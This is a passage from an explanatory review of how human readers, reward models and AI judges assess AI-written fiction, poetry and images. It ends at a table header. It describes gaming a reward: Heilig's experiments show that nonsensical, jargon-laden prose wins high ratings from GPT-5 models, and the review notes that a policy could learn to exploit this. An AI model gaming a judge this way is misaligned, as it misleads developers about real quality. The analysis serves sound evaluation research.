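For GPT-4o, fine-tuning moved the trained readers from a strong preference for human writing to a modest preference for AI. The general readers already preferred the AI passages, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. But the starting figure of 19.3% is for GPT-4o alone. The trained readers chose prompted Claude's passages 43.3% of the time, which isn't statistically distinguishable from an even split, so experts' dislike of AI prose varied greatly between models before fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues also express the 57.8% as an odds ratio of 1.87, which makes the preference sound stronger than it is. A rate of 57.8% means the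 AI won about 1.4 times for each win by a human writer.

Fine-tuning used no scores or rewards. It trained the model to predict each next word the author had written, so a 400-word excerpt supplied about 400 separate corrections, whereas a reward model would have supplied one number for a whole passage. The result suggests that the faults experts disliked in prompted GPT-4o came largely from its default style, not from an inability to write better prose. Automated detectors support this reading. The more accurate of the two used flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained only about 16% of the link between a prompted passage's detector score and the trained readers' dislike of it, so most of what put them off remains unidentified.

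Human judgement still entered the process, but before training began. Publishers had selected the books, prize juries had honoured many of the authors, and five doctoral students in English literature had helped to choose the 50 names. These people were, in effect, Hume's critics. Using their verdict this way is cheap (the median cost was $81 per author), but it only works where admired examples exist. Learning from Marilynne Robinson's novels teaches a model to write like her, but not to tell which of its own drafts is best or to develop a manner that nobody has used yet.

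The task also favoured imitation, because the human writers had to adopt someone else's voice and neither side had to invent a plot, since the events in every passage came from a published book. The 57.8% figure is based on 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones. Results also varied by author. Across all readers, most of whom were general readers, the AI won 92% of quality comparisons for passages imitating Cheryl Strayed and 49% for those imitating Kazuo Ishiguro.

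In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters and how particular images or sentence structures served the meaning. The two groups were applying different tests, so the general readers were probably not just applying the trained writers' standards less accurately.

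The researchers also told 21 of the writers that they had sometimes preferred AI passages. Several then questioned their criteria or lost confidence in their judgement, and some came to value the process and intention behind writing rather than the finished text. Their blind verdicts therefore did not always match their considered ones. Hume might treat the blind verdict as free of prejudice. A reader who thinks a story is partly an act of communication could reply that knowing who wrote it, and why, is part of understanding it. A developer who collects expert labels has to decide which verdict to ask for.

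### The kitsch argument and quick ratings

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) proposes kitsch as an explanation for why readers like AI writing that also seems hollow. It uses three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts subjects that reliably trigger stock emotions, such as childhood or lost love. It presents them competently and conventionally, so people recognise them at once. It adds nothing to what the audience already associates with the subject, which is why it has little artistic value even when it is pretty.

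They argue that current training almost inevitably produces this kind of writing. Predicting the next word favours common phrasing and themes, and training on human preferences then rewards whatever pleases the most raters. A model also has no experience of its own to communicate, so in their view its work lacks artistic intention.

The argument about preference training is the most persuasive, because it follows from what a reward model does. The fine-tuning experiment weakens the argument about prediction. GPT-4o learned each author's style by predicting the next word, and trained readers praised some of the results for their idiosyncratic voices. Conventional prose seems to depend more on which texts a model learns from and what later training rewards than on next-word prediction itself. Klinge and colleagues could answer that a borrowed style is what Kulka had in mind, since kitsch copies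 styles that other artists invented. They may be right, but then even work that experts prefer in a blind comparison could count as kitsch, and blind preference would no longer settle artistic value. The argument about intention is a claim about what art is, so ratings can't confirm or refute it.

Their experiment tested a narrower claim. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o reduce each to a one-sentence premise, then write a new story from it. In a pilot study, 60 online participants chose the kitschier story in each pair and split almost exactly evenly, because they meant different things by "kitsch", as their written definitions showed. In the main study, 101 new participants first chose one of four definitions and then applied it.

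| Chosen definition of kitsch | Participants | Ratings that found the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and grasp | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky or niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

Under the two definitions close to Kulka's, participants usually found the AI story kitschier. Yet they rated it the more enjoyable story in 67% of all ratings, with little difference between the groups. People who defined kitsch as ease of reading enjoyed the AI story 80% of the time when they judged it the kitschier of the two, and 52% of the time when they didn't.

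Klinge and colleagues conclude that studies of AI art shouldn't use enjoyment as their only measure. Their data support this advice, but support the broader theory less firmly. All the AI stories came from one model, and the premises may have pushed it towards sentimentality. For example, one premise includes a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair", which the original story conveys through a man drinking on a park bench. Also, nobody in the experiment rated artistic value directly.

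Participants read five pairs of stories, about 5,000 words in total, and completed the whole survey in 22 minutes on average. At an ordinary reading speed, that left little time to reread anything. Ratings collected this way favour stories that work immediately, and they don't show whether a story improves on a second reading or whether the reader remembers it a month later. Researchers could test how much the timing matters by asking the same readers again after a delay. If the preference for AI stories shrank, the quick ratings that developers use to train reward models would be measuring only part of what readers value.

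Lay readers' judgments also depend on what they are asked. In the five-sentence experiment, they rated creativity, and elaborate vocabulary raised the scores they gave. The general readers who compared literary passages chose the better-written one, and many cited ease of reading. So lay readers don't have a single preference that a signal could match.

### Individual taste and random variation

Readers also differ within these groups. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative answers to the same open-ended request, both as scores from 1 to 5 and as strong or weak preferences between two answers. On some pairs, the raters were split almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Averaging their ratings would make such a pair look like a tie, even though many raters had a definite preference.

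The paper is better known for claiming that language models all give similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that evidence, partly because the original researchers collected no human answers for comparison. Their objections concern the similarity of the answers and leave the disagreement among raters untouched. (Ismayilzada and colleagues did have human stories on the same words, and these varied more than the AI ones.)

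A split vote can reflect firm but opposite tastes or general indifference, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result in both cases. The difference determines how much it would help a judge to know the individual reader. If 60% of readers firmly prefer the plainer of two stories and 40% the more ornate one, a judge that knew each reader's taste could predict every choice. If every reader instead has a 60% chance of choosing the plainer story, no judge could predict an individual's choice more than 60% of the time. A researcher has to ask the same people about the same pair more than once to distinguish the two cases.

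### The agreement ceiling

Human disagreement limits the score that even a perfect judge can achieve. Suppose a large panel has a majority verdict on every pair of stories, and each rater independently matches that verdict 80% of the time. Two raters agree when both match the panel or both depart from it:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two raters agree with each other 68% of the time. An AI judge that always matches the panel agrees with any one rater 80% of the time, and no judge that gives everyone the same verdict can do better. A judge that agrees with individual raters 80% of the time could therefore be perfect, even though it seems to get one case in five wrong.

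Zheng and colleagues assessed GPT-4 by whether it agreed with people as often as people agree with each other. The same arithmetic shows why meeting that standard is a modest achievement. If a judge matches the panel 85% of the time, with errors independent of the raters', it agrees with a single rater 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 71%, of the time. That is more than the 68% of the time that two raters agree, yet the judge contradicts the panel on 15% of pairs. To measure that 15%, a researcher has to compare the judge with a large panel, because the majority of three such raters matches the large panel only about 90% of the time.

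If P is the rate at which two raters agree, the ceiling for a judge's agreement with one rater is

(1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

This gives 80% when P is 0.68. The true ceiling is a little lower if raters agree more on some pairs than on others. Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Combining their kappas for writing quality with the shares of readers who chose the AI passages gives approximate values for P and the ceiling:

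| Readers and AI passages | Kappa | Two readers agree | Ceiling for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, prompted | 0.41 | 77% | 86% |
| MFA-trained, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 84% | 91% |
| General, prompted | 0.08 | 55% | 66% |
| General, fine-tuned | 0.12 | 63% | 75% |

Trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI's passage in 58% of comparisons, and any two of them judging the same pair agreed 84% of the time. They therefore mostly shared a standard for which AI passages were better than the human ones and which were worse, and a judge could learn such a standard. General readers preferred AI more clearly overall but agreed much less about particular pairs, and the data can't show how much of that disagreement was due to taste and how much to chance.

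A judge's score should therefore be compared with both the ceiling and the simplest possible rule. A program that always chose the AI passage, without reading either one, would agree with general readers on 70% of the fine-tuned comparisons, which is within about five points of the ceiling.

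## Tests of automatic judges on writing

Researchers test an automatic judge by giving it texts that people have already compared or rated, then measuring how closely its verdicts match the human ones. On creative writing, agreement ranges from 42% to about 80%, and guessing would achieve 50%. Agreement seems to depend more on the texts and the readers than on the choice of judge.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

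Fein and colleagues obtained some of the better results with LitBench, a set of story pairs from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to a prompt and visitors upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The test contains 2,480 pairs.

Vote counts reflect more than quality. An early story has longer to collect votes, and the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten upvotes, the winner (the story with more upvotes) led by at least a quarter of its total, and the winner was posted later than the loser. They then removed pairs until the longer story won only half the time. The rules affected accuracy. Reward models trained on much larger sets of pairs levelled off at about 65% when the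 researchers ignored posting order, and at about 70% when they ignored length.

The rule about posting order selects stories that won despite a handicap, so the difference in appeal is probably larger than in a typical pair. But a pair with 14 votes to 10 could also qualify. If 24 voters chose at random between two equally good stories, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. So some of the labels must be close to noise, and no judge could reach 100% accuracy.

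The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 agreed on 71%, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 70%, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 58%. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on each family of models and kept the most accurate. Three of the six prompts they list asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and a judge could answer that correctly even if it rated the other story as better.

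The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model on 43,827 older pairs from the same site. One was a standard Bradley-Terry model, and the other was a generative reward model, which named the better story in words. The best agreed with the votes 78% of the time. When the generative model wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%. If a judge were as accurate at comparing two models' stories as at predicting these votes, each human verdict would be worth about 1.27 verdicts without the judge at 73% agreement, and about 1.46 at 78%.

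A reward model used in training has to judge AI drafts rather than Reddit posts, and Fein and colleagues tested this too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six online workers then compared the two, choosing the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's picks did no better than chance.

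The 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because it counts the choices of individual readers, who also disagree with one another, while the 78% refers to vote totals. The 57% is still modest, since the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64 should be about the easiest pair to tell apart. Perhaps 64 stories by the same model on one prompt don't differ much, or perhaps the reward model had learned what separates strong from weak Reddit posts and the AI stories varied in other ways.

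### Pairs with the obvious faults removed

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, argue that reward models usually succeed by spotting mistakes. To test taste alone, they built WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by twenty language models. An automatic screen removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the order and the scores differed by at least one point.

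Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. The paper's headline figure for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict is 81.8%, but that is a single model's score in English. The other two models of that kind scored between 50% and 63%.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
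| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasoning reward model) | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasoning reward model) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasoning reward model) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (best standard reward model) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro (AI judge) | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (AI judge) | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI o3, high effort (AI judge) | 48.1% | 42.0% |

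Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. One good result out of three is weak support for that, and something else about the best model, such as its training data, could explain its score. Reasoning did not consistently help the AI judges in their own study, and in LitBench it made a trained judge worse.

The average for standard reward models is also unreliable. Two of the four, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in seven of eight genres and differ by one percentage point in the eighth. Unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to recognise good poems. Leaving out AceMath and the doubtful English row for Skywork-Gemma raises the average to 54.9%. That is still poor, but RM-Mistral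 did learn something, since its 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is far too high to be luck.

The AI judges varied even more. Over 600 pairs, o3's score of 42% is about four standard errors below 50%, so its choices probably weren't random. It seems to have rated highly something that the Chinese annotators marked down. Verdicts like these carry information, but a developer who used them as a reward would train the policy in the wrong direction.

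Ying and colleagues also stress that each judge's accuracy varies widely by genre. AceMath, for example, got only 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs right. The published percentages suggest there were only about 11 such pairs, so it probably got two right. Random guessing would do that badly about once in 30 attempts, and the results table has more than 300 such cells, so the low score may be due to chance. The benchmark can't support firm conclusions about poetry. Many of its other pairs are CVs, product manuals and advertising copy.

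The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Much of this gap comes from a few very long texts, since the medians are about 960 and 790. Even so, a program that always picks the longer text might score above 50%, so its score would be a useful baseline for the 81.8%. The same program would score 50% on LitBench, which was built so that the longer text is preferred in half the pairs.

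### Why the same model can score 71% on one test and 49% on the other

Two AI judges appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 71% of the Reddit verdicts but only 49% of the English verdicts in WritingPreferenceBench. For o4-mini, the figures were 70% and 57%. The choice of model therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results.

The Reddit voters and the trained annotators were looking for different things. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs of Reddit stories and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. The voters seem to reward stories that are immediately entertaining. Ying and colleagues trained their annotators for eight hours to tell creative work from competent but predictable work. A judge that gives higher scores to clear, well-made stories could agree with most of the Reddit voters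 but fail on pairs where both texts are clear and well made.

Hundreds of amateurs with very unequal skill wrote the Reddit stories, whereas every text in the other benchmark came from a capable language model and had passed a screen for mistakes. That benchmark is therefore closer to training, where all the drafts are fluent. The Reddit stories had also been public since 2023 or later, so some judges may have been trained on them.

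A simpler explanation for the reward models' results is their training data. Fein and colleagues' models, which scored 78%, were trained on tens of thousands of verdicts from the community whose taste was being tested. Ying and colleagues tested ready-made models, which scored 52.7%, on the taste of annotators those models had never learned from. The difference is therefore weak evidence about whether reward models can learn taste in general, but it shows that a developer shouldn't expect a model trained on other preferences to match the taste they want.

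These figures will also soon be out of date. Both benchmarks used judges from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in any of the tests described here is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Larger judges generally did better on LitBench, which suggests that later models may improve on 73%. But on the other benchmark, o3 did worse than several lighter models, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge of writing.

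### Scoring human and AI stories on a scale

Developers ask automatic judges to score stories as well as choose between them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested how well such scores match readers' scores. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more from other prompts on the same site. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B scored the same stories, with a separate request for each quality. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story.

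| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers gave the two sets similar ratings. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and the AI stories scored higher on both. The judge gave the AI stories higher scores on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story the maximum score.

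A judge that gives every story a 5 is useless as a reward under GRPO. The instructions may partly explain the uniform scores, because a 5 required only "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, which a competent story can easily provide. The instructions also left out the writing prompt, although the definition of usefulness included whether the story answered it.

For the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. This compares the number of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, correcting for ties. It is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

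The correlation of 0.23 is not as bad as it looks. The judge gave most human stories a 5 for creativity, and so many ties limit the correlation. Suppose it scored ten of the 100 stories below 5. Even if those were the ten that readers liked least, the correlation would be only about 0.43, assuming no ties among the readers' scores. The readers' averages are also noisy, because each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. If two readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.2, even a perfect predictor of a large panel's average would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.6 with the average of two readers. Neither point makes the result for surprise more encouraging, since that correlation is indistinguishable from zero. A twist may not affect the judge's score, or the judge may respond to signs of a twist, such as a sudden revelation, whether or not a reader would have seen it coming.

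The readers' even-handed ratings also need some caution. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading AI prose in both sets, which could have hidden differences in style. If the judge scored the English versions, the judge and those readers assessed different texts.

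A small study in another language found a similar pattern across the qualities. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. Half were by people and half by GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Seven AI judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the same texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the readers'. (This is Spearman's correlation, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's.)

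| Quality | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did best on qualities with fairly definite descriptions and worst on attractiveness, the quality of the six closest to whether a reader likes the text. People may also disagree most about attractiveness, which would limit how high any judge's correlation could be. The second column matters more for training, because a reward has to rank the policy's own writing. Agreement on creativity and emotion was clearly lower in that column.

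Modarres and colleagues tried several common ways to improve the judges. Giving them examples with human scores generally reduced their agreement with people. Letting several models vote or debate didn't help consistently. Small changes to the wording of the request also altered the scores.

### Measures that a program can compute

Tutone and colleagues tested seven simpler measures that a program can compute from a story without a judge. Nearly all of the correlations between these measures and readers' scores fell between −0.2 and 0.2.

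The Creativity Index measures how much of a text is new. For each phrase length L from 5 to 12, the program finds the share of the text's words that don't belong to any phrase of L or more words found in a huge collection of web text. It then adds up these eight shares, so the maximum score is 8. The score's correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07. The measure fails on its own because even a list of random words would score close to 8, since nobody has published that list before.

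Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave each of the N words (strictly, word fragments) the probability P, given the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln P over all N words)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers sometimes use perplexity as a stand-in for surprise, but the readers gave slightly lower marks to stories with higher perplexity. The strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the words are, which can differ from how unpredictable the events are. A writer can describe an astonishing plot turn in ordinary words or fill a dull story with odd ones.

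The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between readers' ratings of elaboration and the repetitiveness of a story's grammar. To measure repetitiveness, the program replaces each word with its part of speech and checks how much a file-compression algorithm can shrink the result. Longer texts usually compress better, and readers may see longer stories as more elaborate, so length could explain some of the correlation.

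Modarres and colleagues had more success with measures they designed for particular qualities. They measured originality by how far a text differed from the others, both overall and on the same topic, fluency by grouping related words, and elaboration by the variety of the vocabulary. These measures matched the readers' ratings about as well as the best AI judge did, or better, at far lower cost.

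The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Persian study's definition of elaboration included lexical richness, so counting different words came close to measuring what the raters had been told to look for. The texts were also very short, and comparing each one with others on its topic gave the program information that a judge reading one text at a time didn't have. Modarres and colleagues don't claim to measure attractiveness or emotion. Programs can measure the parts of quality that someone has managed to define, which leaves out much of what makes a reader enjoy a story.

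### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Tutone and colleagues call their judge's preference for AI stories self-preference. The term is slightly misleading, because the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories. Any bias would be towards the style that language models share rather than towards the judge's own work.

The readers' scores were also higher on average for the AI stories on ten of the eleven qualities, all except surprise. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but 441 sets of ratings of 200 stories are too few to rule out a moderate real preference. So the judge mostly exaggerated a difference that may be real. On novelty, the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher, while the readers scored them 0.15 higher. On overall creativity, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers, but only because the judge gave nearly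 every story a 5.

Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, or how hard its wording was to predict, under the model that did the judging. Perplexity correlated negatively with all eleven of the judge's scores, moderately for originality and novelty and weakly for surprise and creativity. The judge thus tended to give higher marks for originality to stories whose wording it could predict more easily. This may help explain its preference for AI stories. AI prose is usually more predictable to a language model than human prose, so the judge would favor AI stories even without information about who wrote them.

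This explanation also fits some of the results in WritingPreferenceBench. Its annotators gave lower scores to predictable writing, so a judge that favors predictable text would often pick the text they had rejected. Nobody has tested the explanation on those pairs, but it would be easy to check whether the judges chose the text with the lower perplexity.

If the explanation is right, training on such a judge would push a model towards increasingly conventional prose while its originality scores rose. Comparing the judge's average scores with readers' averages wouldn't be enough to detect this. A developer would need pairs of stories that readers consider equally good, one by a person and one by a model, and would then count how often the judge chose the model's story.

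Automatic judges don't always prefer AI writing, however. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5-mini score three kinds of story from 1 to 5. Fifty canonical stories, by writers such as Kafka and Chekhov, averaged 4.02. Thirty pulp stories from old commercial magazines averaged 3.85, and 20 AI stories averaged 2.83.

The opposite ranking doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is free of the bias. The AI stories came from older open models, and Wang and Zhou deliberately included some weak ones. The human stories were also by famous authors instead of anonymous Reddit users. A judge with a moderate preference for AI style could still rank Kafka first.

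### Consistent scores and agreement with readers

Wang and Zhou designed SAGE to make AI evaluation of literature reliable, and they took more care over it than most users of AI judges do. They used literary theory to define twelve cultural, emotional and philosophical qualities for the judge to score separately, instead of asking for a single score. "Psychological interiority", for example, is how much access a story gives to its characters' inner lives. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" gives almost none, though its emotions are complex, which shows why interiority and emotional complexity need separate scores.

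GPT-5-mini assessed each story in five rounds. After its first scores, it checked for unwarranted assumptions, confusion between the three headings, and missing evidence, and then gave a final score. In 98.8% of cases, the score changed by less than 0.3 between the fourth and fifth rounds. A second evaluator then scored the same story, and the two scores were within half a point of each other more than 94% of the time.

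The argument for SAGE is that literary judgement is unreliable when the question is vague but becomes stable with precise definitions and repeated checking. Stability is useful because a reward that changed from one reading to the next would add noise to training, and a judge whose verdicts on the same text vary can't agree closely with anyone else. The ranking of the three kinds of story also gives SAGE some outside support, since generations of critics and teachers chose the canonical stories.

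But the 94% is agreement between two evaluators that are both GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhou acknowledge this and write that validation by professional critics "remains essential". The second evaluator may also not have been independent. According to the main text, it worked without the first one's output, but according to the appendix, it received all five rounds. If the appendix is right, some of the agreement comes from the second evaluator having read the first one's reasons.

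Half a point is also a wide margin when the scores are so close together. The pulp stories' emotional scores average 4.04, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. If they follow a bell curve, an evaluator that gave every pulp story 4.04 without reading them would be within half a point of the actual score about 96% of the time.

In another test, Wang and Zhou gave GPT-5-mini only the title and author of each story and asked it to summarise what critics think. The average score was 3.72, compared with 3.74 when the model read the text. This raises a more basic doubt about whether the model's scores depend on the text itself. Wang and Zhou suggest that both methods may detect the same real qualities, but allow that the model may also draw on what it has learned about famous works when it reads them.

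The near-identical averages can't settle this because, as with the physics essays, they don't show whether the two sets of scores rank individual stories alike. The AI stories make the result harder to interpret, because critics had published no opinions of them for the model to recall. A developer should at least check that a judge's scores depend on the words of the story.

### Changing the text

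One way to test an automatic judge is to damage a good text and see whether its score falls. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) rewrote passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, each in six ways. In one version of the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "spiteful" becomes "mean" and "venom" becomes "anger". Two reasoning models then scored every version out of 10. The table shows how many points the passages lost on average.

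| Change | DeepSeek-R1 (five runs) | QwQ (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Less imagery | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uniform short sentences | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Generic voice | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these together | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The scores depended on the prose. Judges that rewarded only famous names or familiar plots would have given a clumsy paraphrase of *Beloved* most of the original's marks. The losses also varied by author in ways a critic might expect. Rewriting in a generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4.

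Moëll concludes that the judges' scores depend much more on structure than on vocabulary, even though DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often includes praise for an author's choice of words. A judge's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to what it rewards. The comparison between kinds of damage is less secure, because giving a sentence a generic voice replaces nearly all of it, while the vocabulary changes replace only a few words. A fairer test would match the changes by how much human readers thought each one harmed the passage, but Moëll had no human ratings.

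The fame of the passages may still have influenced the results. In an earlier part of the study, DeepSeek-R1 named the author or work in its reasoning for four of five literary passages. Moëll also imitated five literary authors, using new characters and settings, and the imitations averaged 7.8 against 9.3 for the originals. As he points out, the originals were also better written, so the comparison can't separate fame from quality. Good but little-known passages would be a better test. The damage was also severe, and a judge that can detect severe damage to a passage by Woolf may still be unable to choose between two competent drafts.

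A harder test is to make a text worse in a way that the judge likes. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them with more and more words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

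The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", and the models rated it highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it. His research had not yet been peer reviewed.

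This may be compatible with Moëll's finding that vocabulary hardly matters, because the experiments used different judges and changed vocabulary in opposite directions. Moëll replaced striking words with plain ones in well-made sentences, while Heilig added striking words until the sentences stopped being coherent. A judge could treat rare, dramatic words as a sign of ambition without requiring them. Plain words would then lower Orwell's score only a little, while strange ones would greatly raise the score of a text with no other merit.

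For training, Heilig's result is more serious than a low correlation on ordinary stories. Ordinary writers don't produce such sentences, so a test like LitBench would not reveal the weakness, but a policy rewarded more for each step towards nonsense might well learn to exploit it. Heilig also noticed that later models called some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the models after he published similar tests in August 2025. If so, other nonsense phrases might still score highly, and testers would need new ones each time.

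Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved in the research, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are so different. Almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots, he said. He has a point, since readers have admired impressive-sounding prose they didn't understand. Giving Heilig's sentences to human readers would show how much of the effect is peculiar to AI.

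Even if people were equally gullible on average, they would make different mistakes. One reader might admire the haemorrhaging corpus while another laughed at it, and a panel's average would reflect both. A thousand copies of the same AI judge share the same weakness, so asking for more verdicts doesn't remove it. Combining different models may not help much either. When Modarres and colleagues combined votes from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on the Persian texts, the results were not consistently closer to human readers' judgments than those of a single judge.

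## Tests of automatic scores for pictures, music, humour and performance

Many developers of image generators have relied on the same small model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores pictures from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit organisation LAION, built it in 2022. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures that LAION had filtered by this score, and researchers also use the predictor to grade AI-made images. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how Schuhmann made the predictor and tested which pictures it scores highly.

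### How a picture gets a score

The predictor has two parts. An existing model called CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Pictures with similar content and style get similar vectors. A much smaller model then turns the vector into a score. Schuhmann tried several designs and preferred a linear one, which amounts to a weighted sum:

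score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + c

Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the vector. Training sets the weights w and the constant c so that the scores come as close as possible to the ratings people gave to about 430,000 pictures. This takes little computation, because CLIP's vector already represents what a picture shows. But a weighted sum can't make the effect of one feature depend on another. A distorted face would lower a Cubist portrait's score as much as a holiday snapshot's, unless CLIP's vector already represents the two distortions differently.

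The ratings came from three collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Ratings per picture (average) | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Users of an online photography contest, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The contest users judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes, while the AI enthusiasts rated pictures without being given a theme. Schuhmann trained on both kinds of rating as if they measured the same thing. The researchers who compiled AVA had warned against ignoring context, because photographs entered under unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower marks.

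They had also kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, and found that the ones voters disagreed about were often unconventional. Schuhmann's predictor was trained only on the average, so a photograph that half the voters gave 9 and half gave 1 counted the same as one that everybody gave 5. In the other two collections, which supplied 40% of the pictures, most pictures had a single rating, so there was no disagreement to record. Schuhmann also made some design choices by eye, including using each collection once.

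### Styles that score badly

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring genres and styles.

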